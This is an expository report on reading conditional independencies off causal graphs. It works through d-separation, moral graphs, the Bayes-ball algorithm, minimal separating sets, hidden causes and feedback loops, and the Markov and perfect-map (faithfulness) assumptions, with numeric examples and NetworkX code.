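# Reading conditional independence and invariance conditions off a causal graph with d-separation and the perfect-map assumption

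## What a causal graph says about data

A causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects. Each point stands for a variable, an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B, and no sequence of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Researchers in statistics, epidemiology, philosophy and machine learning draw such graphs because the arrows imply that certain variables carry no information about certain others once a third set is known. A rule called d-separation finds these conditional independencies by inspecting the paths in the graph. The perfect-map assumption adds the converse, that the data contain no other independencies. With both, a researcher can derive a list of statements to check from the graph, including statements about what should stay the same when the data come from a different hospital or camera.

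### Conditional independence

Two variables A and B are independent if learning the value of B leaves the probabilities of A unchanged. They are conditionally independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, if this holds for someone who already knows C:

P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), for all values of A, B and C.

Wherever B and C have positive probability, the equation is equivalent to P(A | B, C) = P(A | C) (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). This form is often easier to think with because once we condition on C, also conditioning on B doesn't change the probability of A.

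Suppose, for example, that half of a population are adults and half are children, that 80% of the adults and 20% of the children are tall, that the same percentages have a large vocabulary, and that height and vocabulary are unrelated within each age group. The population then divides as follows.

| | Tall, large vocabulary | Tall, small vocabulary | Short, large vocabulary | Short, small vocabulary |
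|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Children | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Everyone | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Half of all people have a large vocabulary, but among tall people the share is 0.34 / 0.50 = 68%, so height helps predict vocabulary. Among adults, the share is 0.32 / 0.40 = 80% for the tall and 0.08 / 0.10 = 80% for the short, so knowing an adult's height doesn't help predict their vocabulary any further. The same is true of children, for whom the share is 20% whether they are tall or short.

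Conditional independence is a property of a probability distribution, and its definition does not involve causes. Quite different causal structures can produce the same distribution.

### Graphs and the equations behind them

If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following arrows forwards. A path is a sequence of distinct variables in which an arrow joins each to the next, in either direction, so height ← age → vocabulary is a path. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. For example, adding infection to a graph with an arrow from vaccination to survival may replace that arrow with vaccination → infection → survival.

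Behind the graph stands a structural causal model, a set of equations that generates the data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) gives the usual form. Each variable X is a function of its parents and a noise term:

X = f(parents of X, U).

The function f is deterministic, and the noise U covers everything else that affects X. In the basic version the noise terms of different variables are independent of one another. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. A person's background L (education, motivation) affects enrolment A, and both affect later employment Y:

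L = f_L(U_L)
A = f_A(L, U_A)
Y = f_Y(L, A, U_Y)

The functions may have any shape, but the noise terms must be independent, which is a demanding assumption. Wang and colleagues point out that some writers use the name "structural causal model" without requiring this independence.

With independent noise, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ).

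The chain rule of probability, which holds for any variables, splits the joint distribution into P(V₁) × P(V₂ | V₁) × P(V₃ | V₁, V₂) and so on. If the variables are listed with causes before effects, each variable's parents come before it in the list. Given the parents' values, only the variable's own noise is still uncertain, and that noise is independent of all earlier variables. Each factor therefore simplifies to the probability of a variable given only its parents.

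The job-training graph factorises as P(L) × P(A | L) × P(Y | L, A). This is the chain rule, which holds for any three variables, so no data on L, A and Y could contradict it. If the programme instead allots its places by lottery, the graph has no arrow from L to A, and the middle factor becomes P(A). The graph then implies that enrolment (A) is independent of background (L), which data may well refute.

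A causal graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. Pearl (2009) emphasises in *Causal inference in statistics* that an arrow allows for an influence whose strength is still to be determined, while a missing arrow is a claim of zero influence. The online tutorial *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* gives an example with four variables and only three of the six possible arrows, A → B, A → D and C → D. The factorisation is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C) × P(D | A, C). If every variable has two values, an unrestricted distribution takes 15 numbers to specify and this one takes 8. The reduction comes entirely from the claims that C is independent of A and B together and that D is independent of B given A and C.

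### Chain, fork and collider

When a path between A and B passes through a variable C, the two arrows at C form a chain, a fork or a collider.

In a chain, A → C → B, A influences B through C. Suppose a fair coin sets a bit A, a relay station passes it on as C, and a receiver records what arrives as B. Each transmission is correct with probability 0.8. If A = 1, then B = 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and if A = 0, the probability is 0.32. But if we know that C = 1, then B = 1 with probability 0.8 whatever A was. So A and B are dependent, but they are independent given C.

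A fork, A ← C → B, has a common cause in the middle. Height and vocabulary follow this pattern, with age group as C, and the numbers are the same as for the relay, 0.68 without knowledge of C and 0.8 with it. If 1 stands for tall, adult and large vocabulary, all eight joint probabilities are the same in the two examples. No amount of data on these three variables alone could therefore show whether it came from the relay or from the population of adults and children.

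The two-way split by age works less well in reality than the example suggests. Taller children tend to be older, and older children know more words, so the label "child" would leave some dependence between height and vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such coarse measurement among the situations in which the independencies that a graph implies can fail. Another is a pair of variables that overlap by definition, such as two totals that include the same item.

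In a collider, A → C ← B, both arrows point at C. Let A and B be independent tosses of two fair coins, and let C be the event that at least one shows heads. Before we learn whether C occurred, P(A = heads) is 1/2 whatever B shows. Learning that C occurred rules out only tails–tails. A shows heads in two of the three equally likely outcomes left, so P(A = heads | C) = 2/3. If we then learn that B shows heads, two outcomes remain and A shows heads in one of them, so P(A = heads | C, B = heads) = 1/2. If B shows tails instead, A must be heads. The coins are therefore dependent given C, although neither affects the other. Pearl connects this with Berkson's paradox (1946), in which observing a common effect of two independent causes makes them dependent.

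Knowing the middle variable removes the dependence between the outer two variables in a chain or a fork and creates one in a collider. Because of this reversal, reading independencies off a larger graph requires a rule. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) reserves "collider" for cases in which no arrow joins the two causes. In the more common usage, a variable is a collider on a particular path whenever two arrowheads on that path meet at it, and it may be a non-collider on another path.

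### What makes a graph causal

Even if the relay and the fork yield identical data, the direction of their arrows matters when somebody intervenes. Intervening on A means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. In the structural causal model, a constant replaces the equation for A, and in the graph, the arrows into A disappear. Pearl writes this intervention as do(A = a).

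If we force the first bit of the relay to 1, the receiver still records a 1 with probability 0.68, because the bit travels down the chain as before. If we make everyone in the population tall, the share of people with a large vocabulary stays at 50%. We calculate these probabilities by deleting the factor for A from the factorisation. For the fork, that leaves P(C) × P(B | C), and summing over C gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The arrows here could point either way in a graph that only summarises correlations, but in a causal graph one direction would give the wrong prediction.

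The same deletion separates an effect from a correlation in the job-training example. Suppose half of the people are motivated, and 80% of the motivated and 20% of the others enrol. Among the motivated, 70% of participants and 60% of non-participants find work. Among the others, 40% of participants and 30% of non-participants do. The programme adds ten percentage points in either group, so enrolling everybody rather than nobody also adds ten. But overall, 64% of participants find work against 36% of non-participants, a gap of 28 points, mostly because the participants were more motivated to begin with.

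These predictions also depend on the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others intact. This assumption can fail. For example, Wang and colleagues mention treatments that alter how patients behave or how they report the outcome, and such treatments also change the equation for the outcome.

Researchers read diagrams causally before they had a rule for extracting independencies from them. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows from causes to effects in the 1920s. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleagues developed that rule, d-separation, along with Bayesian networks, which are graphs for probabilistic prediction and diagnosis. Pearl (2022) recalls in an interview in *Causal Inference* that the group did not dare to state causal assumptions explicitly, although the arrows in their networks always ran from causes to effects. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines,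 at Carnegie Mellon University, represented interventions by removing arrows, and in 1993 they published *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a book on inferring causal structure from data.

### Hidden causes and selection

The noise terms are independent only if the graph contains every common cause of its variables. Often a common cause has not been measured. One can either draw it and mark it as unobserved, or leave it out and join its two effects with a double-headed arrow, A ↔ B. If A ↔ B is added to the graph A → C → B, conditioning on C no longer makes A and B independent, because the hidden cause still connects them.

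A missing double-headed arrow is therefore an assumption too. Pearl counts seven assumptions in the three-variable chain: four absent single-headed arrows and three absent double-headed ones. An observational study can't test any of the seven individually, but it can test their joint implication that the two end variables are independent given the middle one. Elsewhere, Pearl advises assuming a double-headed arrow between every pair of variables and deleting one only for a good reason. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) quotes this advice with approval. The advice is sound, but following it strictly would leave few independencies to test.

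A naive graph also leaves out selection into the sample. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) adds a variable S that equals 1 for the members of the population whose values the study recorded. If people with more education answer a questionnaire about education more often, an arrow runs from education to S. Every analysis of the sample is conditional on S = 1, even if the analyst has not considered selection, and a larger sample does not remove this conditioning.

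When two variables both affect S, selecting on S can make them dependent, as in the coin example. Chen and colleagues describe a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. A car starts if and only if its battery is charged and its starter works, and the two are independent across all cars. Suppose each fails 10% of the time. Then 19% of cars do not start, and the battery is flat in 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%, of those. If the mechanic finds that the starter works, the battery must be flat. If the starter is broken, the probability that the battery is flat falls back to 10%.

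One can draw this by including S in the graph and marking its value as fixed. Chen and colleagues show that one can also drop S and put a double-headed arrow between battery and starter, so that the same symbol covers hidden causes and hidden selection. In the shorter drawing, however, variables that affect selection may lose their meaning under intervention. For example, replacing the battery before the first attempt to start the car would have changed which cars reached the mechanic.

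D-separation identifies which independencies must hold in any data that a completed causal graph describes, whatever the size of the graph or the strength of its arrows. The arrows alone do not determine which dependencies one may assume, because two routes of influence can cancel and leave no trace in the data. The perfect-map assumption rules out such cases.

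## Running the d-separation test

D-separation works path by path. Let X, Y and Z be sets of variables with no members in common. Z blocks a path between a variable in X and a variable in Y if the path contains

- a non-collider that is in Z, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. The factorisation of the distribution then guarantees that X ⊥ Y | Z. If any path stays open, X and Y are d-connected given Z. The "d" stands for "directional", as Geiger and Pearl (2013) explain in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, which dates from 1988.

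The rule extends the behavior of chains, forks and colliders to paths of any length. A collider's descendants matter because observing an effect of the collider gives information about the collider.

### Six variables, path by path

The example graph has six arrows: A → B, A → C, F → C, B → D, C → D and D → E.

The two paths between B and C are B ← A → C and B → D ← C. Suppose we know A. A blocks the first path because it is the middle of a fork. D blocks the second because the arrowheads meet at D and we know neither D nor its only descendant, E. A therefore d-separates B from C.

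Suppose we also know E. A still blocks B ← A → C, but E descends from the collider D, so knowing E opens B → D ← C. B and C are therefore d-connected given A and E.

To see how E has this effect, hold A fixed and let B and C be the two fair coins from the earlier example. D is the event that at least one shows heads, and E is a report about D that is correct 80% of the time. Given a report that D occurred, B shows heads with probability 0.5 if C shows heads and 0.8 if C shows tails. If we observed D itself, these probabilities would be 0.5 and 1. Conditioning on E therefore makes B and C dependent, but less strongly than conditioning on D does.

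The paths between F and A are F → C ← A and F → C → D ← B ← A. If we condition on nothing, the collider C blocks the short path and the collider D blocks the long one, so F and A are d-separated. If we condition on C, the short path opens. The long path is still blocked, because C is the middle of a chain on it, but one open path is enough to make F and A d-connected given C.

F and B are d-separated given A and C because both paths between them are blocked. On F → C ← A → B, C is a collider, so conditioning on it unblocks the path at C, but conditioning on A blocks the path because A is the middle of a fork. On F → C → D ← B, C is a non-collider, so conditioning on it blocks the path. If we conditioned only on C, the first path would be open and F and B would be d-connected.

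### Checking a query with the moral graph

Another method replaces the path rules with ordinary connectedness in an undirected graph:

1. Keep only the variables in X, Y and Z and their ancestors.
2. Join any two parents that share a child.
3. Drop the arrowheads.
4. Delete the variables in Z.
5. Look for a route from X to Y. If there is none, Z d-separates X from Y.

The graph after step 3 is known as the moral graph, because step 2 "marries" the parents.

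To test whether B and C are d-separated given A, in step 1 we keep A, B, C and F. A and F share the child C, so we join them. The lines are then A–B, A–C, F–C and A–F. Deleting A leaves no path between B and C, so they are d-separated given A.

When we test B and C given A and E, step 1 keeps all six variables, because the other five are ancestors of E. We again join A and F, and we also join B and C because they share the child D. After we delete A and E, the line between B and C remains, so B and C are d-connected given A and E.

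Both answers match the path-by-path results. The two answers differ only because of step 1. If we had kept D in the query about A alone, we would have joined B to C and reached the wrong answer. We therefore have to rebuild the moral graph whenever a query involves different ancestors.

### The reachability algorithm

Listing paths by hand is feasible for six variables, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Suppose a graph is a row of twenty diamonds, where neighbouring diamonds share a corner and each diamond has two routes from its left corner to its right corner. The graph has only 61 variables and 80 arrows, but more than a million (2²⁰) paths run from one end to the other.

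A computer can test d-separation without listing every path by finding every variable that an open path reaches. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, first published in 1990, did this by marking every variable that is in Z or has a descendant in Z, then searching outwards without following any pair of consecutive arrows that the rule forbids. Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, first published in 1998, simplified the search by imagining a ball that travels along the arrows in either direction. The ball's move at each variable depends only on whether it arrived from a parent or a child and whether the variable is in Z.

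| The ball arrives from | Variable not in Z | Variable in Z |
|---|---|---|
| a child | continues to all parents and all children | stops |
| a parent | continues to all children | bounces back to all parents |

The ball starts at X as if it had just arrived from a child. Let X be B and let Z contain A and E. From B, the ball goes to the parent A, where it stops, and to the child D. D is not in Z and the ball came from a parent, so it continues to E. E is in Z, so the ball bounces back up to D. It now arrives at D from a child, so it continues to C, and from C to F. C and F are therefore d-connected to B given A and E.

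If Z contains only A, the ball still goes from B to D and on to E, but E has no children and does not send it back. The search ends without reaching C or F, so this one run shows that A d-separates B from both.

The ball method doesn't require a list of descendants. The ball gets from B to C along B → D → E ← D ← C, passing through D twice and turning round at E. A route that may visit a variable more than once is called a walk, and walks make the definition simpler. In *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs*, van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor (2018) define a walk as connecting two variables if all the colliders on it, and no other variables on it, are in Z. The appendix of *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs* (2022) notes that this avoids checking every collider's descendants separately, which would be slow.

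The ball could bounce between D and E forever, so the algorithm records each visit. Arriving at a variable a second time from the same side cannot lead anywhere new, so the algorithm processes each variable at most twice, once when the ball arrives from a parent and once when it arrives from a child. The ball also crosses each arrow at most once in each direction. For n variables and m arrows, the running time is proportional to n + m, written O(n + m). Reading the graph takes about as long, so no algorithm can do much better in general.

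The search is fast in practice. *Algorithmics for Graphical Separation Criteria* (Chavira-Flores, Weichwald and Henckel, 2026) reports average times on a laptop of 0.7 milliseconds for random graphs of 4,096 variables with few arrows and 82 milliseconds for those with many.

Shachter's version also finds which conditional distributions a calculation may need. These are the distributions of the variables from which the ball travels to their parents, or would if they had any. Computing P(B | A) requires only the distribution of B given A. Computing P(B | A, E) may require the distributions of B, C, D, E and F, but never that of A.

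For a small graph, checking paths is usually the best choice because it shows which variable blocks or opens each path. The moral graph is easier when two variables have many paths between them and we have only one query. Reachability suits software, especially when we want every variable d-separated from a given one. Geiger and colleagues note that the moral graph method would require a new graph for each candidate variable in this task.

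They also estimated that a single check with the moral graph takes time proportional to the square of the number of variables, which was too optimistic. In *Linear-Time Primitives for Algorithm Development in Graphical Causal Inference*, Wienöbst, Weichwald and Henckel (2025) proved that building the moral graph is computationally equivalent to multiplying Boolean matrices (tables of zeros and ones), and no known method multiplies them that fast.

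### Listing everything the graph implies

So far we have chosen the queries ourselves. We can get a list that covers the whole graph by ordering the variables so that causes precede effects, and then stating that each variable is independent of its other predecessors given its parents. Geiger and Pearl call this a causal input list and work through one for our graph without F. With F included and the variables in the order A, F, B, C, D, E, the list is as follows.

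| Variable | Parents | Statement | Missing arrows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | none | F ⊥ A | A–F |
| B | A | B ⊥ F \| A | B–F |
| C | A, F | C ⊥ B \| A, F | B–C |
| D | B, C | D ⊥ {A, F} \| B, C | A–D, D–F |
| E | D | E ⊥ {A, B, C, F} \| D | A–E, B–E, C–E, E–F |

Six variables form fifteen pairs. Arrows join six of them, and the other nine each appear once in the last column.

These five statements imply all the others. The derivations use four rules, the semi-graphoid rules, which hold for conditional independence in any probability distribution. X, Y, W and Z stand for sets of variables:

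- **Symmetry:** if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z.
- **Decomposition:** if X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z.
- **Weak union:** if X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z, then X ⊥ W | {Z, Y}.
- **Contraction:** if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | {Z, Y}, then X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z.

By decomposition, if X is independent of Y and W jointly, then X is independent of Y alone. By weak union, the same premise implies that X is independent of W given Y. Contraction goes in the other direction. If X is independent of Y, and also independent of W given Y, then X is independent of Y and W jointly.

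For example, the list contains B ⊥ F | A and, after applying symmetry, B ⊥ C | A, F. Contraction combines them into B ⊥ {C, F} | A. Decomposition then gives B ⊥ C | A, and weak union gives B ⊥ F | A, C. We found both earlier by inspecting paths. B ⊥ {C, F} | A is an instance of the general result that a variable, given its parents, is independent of all variables that do not descend from it.

Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, another paper from 1988, proved that, for any such graph, a d-separation holds if and only if the four rules can derive the corresponding statement from the list. Any order that puts causes first therefore works. Placing B before F, for instance, changes some of the statements but not what can be derived from the list.

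Each of the fifteen pairs of variables can be checked for d-separation given any of the sixteen subsets of the other four, which makes 240 checks. These yield 57 d-separations, all of which follow from the five statements in the list. An analyst who wants to test the graph on data can therefore start with those five.

A fifth rule, intersection, infers X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z from X ⊥ W | {Z, Y} and X ⊥ Y | {Z, W}. It is guaranteed to hold if every combination of values has positive probability, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that Y and W are two copies of the same measurement and that X depends on it. Once we know either copy, the other tells us nothing more about X, so both premises hold. The conclusion is false because the two copies together are informative about X.

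### Finding a small separating set

Often we know which two variables we want to separate and need to find a set that d-separates them. If no arrow joins them and we have measured every variable, such a set always exists. If some variables are unmeasured, or too expensive to measure, we need to know whether the remaining ones contain such a set.

Van der Zander and colleagues use all available ancestors of the two variables as the candidate separating set. If this set does not separate them, no other set of available variables will. For example, if A is unmeasured, the only measured ancestor of B and C, apart from B and C themselves, is F. Conditioning on F leaves the path B ← A → C open, so no set of measured variables separates B and C.

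The candidate separating set is often larger than necessary. A separating set is minimal if removing any of its variables would open a path, and minimum if no separating set is smaller. For F and E, the candidate is {A, B, C, D}. The set {A, C} is minimal, because removing C opens the path F → C → D → E and removing A opens the path F → C ← A → B → D → E. But {A, C} is not minimum, because D alone separates F from E.

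*Finding Minimal d-separators in Linear Time and Applications* (van der Zander and Liśkiewicz, 2020) gives a linear-time algorithm for finding a minimal set. The version in NetworkX, a Python graph library, starts with the candidate set and runs two searches with a modified Bayes-ball. The first search keeps only the members that the ball can reach from one of the variables, and the second keeps only those that it can then reach from the other. Starting from F, the ball reaches C, bounces up to A and stops, and the result is {A, C}. Starting from E, it gets no further than D, and the result is {D}. The function can therefore return a different set when we swap its two arguments.

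*Structural Dimension Reduction in Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives a recipe for finding the minimal separating set closest to a chosen variable. It removes everything except the two variables being separated and their ancestors. From what remains, it takes the chosen variable's parents, children and children's other parents, and keeps those that the other variable can reach. For F, this again gives {A, C}.

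A smaller set is not always better, because some variables are expensive or hard to measure well. Van der Zander and colleagues therefore let the user assign a cost to each variable and search for the set with the lowest total cost. The running time of their method grows with the cube of the number of variables.

Sometimes we have to condition on a variable, for example because it determined who entered the sample. F and B are independent without any conditioning. But if we have to condition on C, we must also condition on A, because conditioning on C alone opens the path F → C ← A → B.

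### Hidden causes and feedback loops

The same path rule works in graphs that contain double-headed arrows for hidden causes, where researchers call it m-separation. A variable is a collider on a path if both of its edges on that path point into it, and a double-headed arrow points into the variables at both ends.

If A is unmeasured, we can remove it and draw B ↔ C in its place. B and C then have no separating set. F and B are still independent, because C is a collider on F → C ↔ B. D and F are still independent given B and C. Conditioning on C opens the path F → C ↔ B → D at C, but conditioning on B blocks it. Of the nine pairs without an arrow, five can still be separated using the measured variables. The other four are B and C, and the three pairs that include A.

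If B is also unmeasured, the hidden route C ← A → B → D becomes C ↔ D, alongside the arrow C → D. No edge joins F and D, yet no measured set separates them. Only conditioning on C blocks F → C → D, but doing so opens F → C ↔ D. With hidden causes, a missing edge therefore does not guarantee an independence. Some researchers prefer maximal ancestral graphs, which add an edge between such pairs so that every missing edge again corresponds to a separating set. In these graphs, X → Y means only that X is a direct or indirect cause of Y.

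D-separation may not hold in graphs with feedback loops, because the distribution no longer splits into one factor per variable given its parents. It remains valid if all equations are linear and all variables are normally distributed. Pearl and Dechter (1996) claimed in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* that it also holds for discrete variables if the noise terms uniquely determine all values. Neal (2011) gave a counterexample in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* and showed that a stronger condition is necessary.

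For nonlinear systems with loops, researchers commonly use a more conservative rule, sigma-separation. Under it, a known non-collider blocks a path only if, on that path, it points to a variable outside its own loop or cluster of interlocking loops. If four variables form a ring in which each causes the next, d-separation implies that opposite variables are independent given the other two, but sigma-separation does not. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (2022) notes that the two rules coincide when the graph has no loops. Sigma-separation also holds only under certain conditions, and *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) proposes another rule, p-separation, for any consistent model whose variables take finitely many values.

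### Software and common errors

In NetworkX, a few lines reproduce several of the results above:

```
import networkx as nx
G = nx.DiGraph([("A","B"), ("A","C"), ("F","C"),
                ("B","D"), ("C","D"), ("D","E")])
nx.is_d_separator(G, {"B"}, {"C"}, {"A"})        # True
nx.is_d_separator(G, {"B"}, {"C"}, {"A", "E"})   # False
nx.find_minimal_d_separator(G, "F", "E")         # {"A", "C"}
nx.find_minimal_d_separator(G, "E", "F")         # {"D"}
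```

R users can use DAGitty, in which van der Zander and colleagues implemented their algorithms, or the newer package caugi. The test file *test separation* (2026) checks caugi's search for minimal separating sets against cases adapted from NetworkX. CIfly, by Wienöbst and colleagues, works in both R and Python. It stores each algorithm as a small table of rules like the one for the ball, so researchers can adapt the search to another kind of graph by editing a text file. Chavira-Flores and colleagues used CIfly to implement sigma-separation, among other criteria. On their densest graphs with 4,096 variables, a sigma-separation search took about 28 seconds, several hundred times as long as d-separation.

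However, software will not correct a misunderstanding of the rule, and three misunderstandings are common. One is forgetting the descendants of colliders. This mistake is easy to make. NetworkX's documentation explains descendants at length, but one of its summary sentences omits them and describes a collider as blocking the path whenever the collider itself is unknown. The code handles descendants correctly.

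Another error is to condition on every available variable in the belief that more information can only help. B and C are independent given A, but dependent given all four other variables. A and F also become dependent when we condition on the other four. These are the two pairs of parents that the moral graph joins.

In applied work this mistake can bias an estimated effect. Van der Zander and colleagues give the example of a study of whether low education raises the risk of diabetes. Family income affects both a person's education and their mother's risk of diabetes, and the mother's diabetes and her genes both affect the person's own risk. Adjusting for the mother's diabetes blocks the path

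education ← income → mother's diabetes → diabetes,

but it opens

education ← income → mother's diabetes ← mother's genes → diabetes.

Adjusting for income alone blocks both paths, as does adjusting for both the mother's diabetes and her genes. If the study measured neither income nor genes, the graph would not show whether adjusting for the mother's diabetes would reduce or increase the bias.

The remaining error is to treat a variable that is a collider on one path as a collider on every path. Someone who therefore keeps C out of every conditioning set will never separate F from D, because only conditioning on C blocks the path F → C → D. Conditioning on C opens another path, so the set must also contain A or B, either of which blocks it.

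If the graph is correct, a finding of d-separation from any of these programs establishes conditional independence. Inferring dependence from d-connection requires the perfect-map assumption, although NetworkX's documentation treats d-connection as implying dependence.

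## Which conclusions need the perfect-map assumption

We need only the Markov condition to conclude from a graph that two variables are independent. It states that every d-separation in the graph is a conditional independence in the distribution. We need the perfect-map assumption to conclude that variables are dependent, that the data will violate some condition, or that an independence in the data means an arrow is missing from the graph.

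The Markov condition cannot imply a dependence, because it holds even when all the variables are independent. For example, let A to F be the results of six separate coin tosses. Their distribution factorises according to the six-variable graph from the previous section, because the factorisation allows P(B | A) to be the same for both values of A. Of the 240 checks on pairs of variables in that graph, 57 gave d-separations, and the coin tosses satisfy all the corresponding independences. The other 183 gave d-connections, but the coin tosses are independent in those cases too.

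Machine-learning papers often cite d-separation and the perfect-map assumption together. For example, *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) studies how to train a model on several data sources so that it works on new ones. It uses both to derive the conditional independencies that all its data must satisfy, but d-separation and the Markov condition are enough for that step.

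### I-maps, D-maps and perfect maps

A graph is an I-map (independence map) of a distribution if every d-separation in the graph is an independence in the distribution. It is a D-map (dependence map) if every independence in the distribution is a d-separation in the graph. Equivalently, every d-connection in a D-map is a dependence, a property called faithfulness. A perfect map is both an I-map and a D-map.

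In the relay example, A → C → B, the only independence is A ⊥ B | C. Here is how four graphs compare with that distribution.

| Graph | I-map? | D-map? |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | yes | yes |
| A → C → B, plus A → B | yes | no, it misses A ⊥ B \| C |
| A → C, with B unconnected | no, it wrongly makes B independent of A and C | yes |
| A → C ← B | no, it wrongly makes A and B independent | no, it misses A ⊥ B \| C |

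Either property is easy to get on its own. *Modeling and Estimation of Discrete-Time Reciprocal Processes via Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2016) points out that a graph joining every pair of variables is an I-map of any distribution because it implies no independencies. A graph with no arrows is a D-map of any distribution because it implies every possible independence.

A perfect map need not be the true causal graph. The fork A ← C → B is also a perfect map of the relay data, although the signal travels from A to B.

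The perfect-map assumption has several names. Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, first published in 1995, notes that Spirtes and colleagues call the distribution "faithful", Pearl and Verma call it "stable", and Pearl calls the graph a "perfect map". *Practically Perfect* (2012) calls the distribution "perfect", and *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (2013) uses "dag-isomorphic" for a set of independencies that some graph captures exactly.

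"Faithfulness" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because its definition varies. *On the Independencies Hidden in the Structure of a Probabilistic Logic Program* (2023) includes the Markov condition in it, so a faithful distribution is one with a perfect map. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, define faithfulness and the Markov condition as separate implications, as this report does. The difference rarely affects a result, since researchers who assume faithfulness nearly always assume the Markov condition too. But it makes it unclear which half of the perfect-map assumption a given step uses.

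### Why d-separation guarantees independence

The guarantee that d-separations are independencies is called soundness, and it follows from the factorisation. Take the claim B ⊥ C | A in the six-variable graph, where the joint distribution is

P(A) × P(F) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, F) × P(D | B, C) × P(E | D).

We first remove the variables that are neither in the claim nor ancestors of a variable in it. Summing over E removes the last factor, because the probabilities of E add up to 1 whatever D is. Summing over D then removes P(D | B, C) for the same reason. We can sort what remains into two groups:

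P(A, B, C, F) = P(B | A) × [P(A) × P(F) × P(C | A, F)].

B appears only in the first group, and C and F appear only in the second. Summing over F leaves P(A, B, C) = P(B | A) × P(A, C). Dividing by P(A, C) gives P(B | A, C) = P(B | A), so B is independent of C given A.

The general proof follows the same steps. After we remove the non-ancestors, each remaining factor contains one variable and its parents. The moral graph joins all of these to one another. If deleting Z from the moral graph disconnects X from Y, no factor contains variables from both sides, so the product splits into a function of X's side and Z times a function of Y's side and Z. Summing out the extra variables on each side leaves a function of X and Z times a function of Y and Z, which makes X and Y independent given Z.

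The proof also shows why the split fails when we condition on E, a descendant of the collider D. We can no longer sum E and D away, so the factor P(D | B, C), which contains both B and C, stays in the product.

The argument does not depend on how strong any arrow is, or on whether it has any effect. *Theory-independent limits on correlations from generalised Bayesian networks* (2014) uses the same two steps, removing outside descendants and splitting the rest, for networks whose hidden common causes may be quantum systems.

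Verma and Pearl proved soundness from the four semi-graphoid rules alone, adding the variables one at a time, causes first. The most interesting case is a claim X ⊥ Y | {Z, n}, where n is the variable just added. All arrows at n point into it, so conditioning on n would connect X and Y if both had open paths to n given Z. If the graph d-separates X from Y given Z and n, at least one of them must be d-separated from n given Z. If that is Y, the rules give Y ⊥ {X, n} | Z, and weak union moves n into the condition.

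Because this proof uses only the four rules, it also applies to other relations that obey them. Geiger and Pearl mention partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after linear adjustment for others. If each variable has zero partial correlation with its other predecessors given its parents, then every d-separation in the graph implies a zero partial correlation. An analyst can therefore use linear regressions to check the graph even when the variables are not normally distributed.

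### What completeness does and does not promise

Completeness is the converse of soundness. Geiger and colleagues give a theorem that covers both: a graph d-separates X from Y given Z if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. So if the graph d-connects X and Y given Z, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution, but they may be independent in others, as in the six-coin example.

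We prove completeness by picking an open path and building a distribution that makes the variables at its ends dependent. For example, the path F → C ← A → B is open given C. Let F and A be fair coins, let B copy A, and let C record whether F and A match. D and E are unrelated coins. This distribution factorises according to the graph. If we know from C that F and A match, B must equal F, so F and B are dependent given C. If we do not know C, knowing B does not help us predict F, as the graph requires.

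This construction handles one d-connection at a time, so it doesn't establish whether a single distribution can have all 183 dependencies. For normally distributed variables, Geiger and Pearl, and separately Spirtes and colleagues, had shown that such a distribution always exists. Meek proved the same for discrete variables, for any graph and any number of values per variable.

His proof turns each independence into an equation. In the relay, let a be the probability that A = 1. Let c₁ and c₀ be the probabilities that C = 1 when A is 1 and 0, and let b₁ and b₀ be the probabilities that B = 1 when C is 1 and 0. A and B are independent exactly when

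a(1 − a)(c₁ − c₀)(b₁ − b₀) = 0.

With the numbers from the relay, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, so A and B are dependent. In larger graphs too, each independence amounts to one or more polynomial equations in the entries of the probability tables. If the graph does not imply the independence, a construction like the one above violates it, so at least one of its equations fails for some choice of entries. The solutions of that equation have zero volume in the space of possible entries, just as a curve has zero area in a plane. A graph has only finitely many possible independence statements, and finitely many sets of zero volume cannot fill the space. A single choice of entries can therefore violate every independence that the graph does not imply, and the resulting distribution has the graph as a perfect map.

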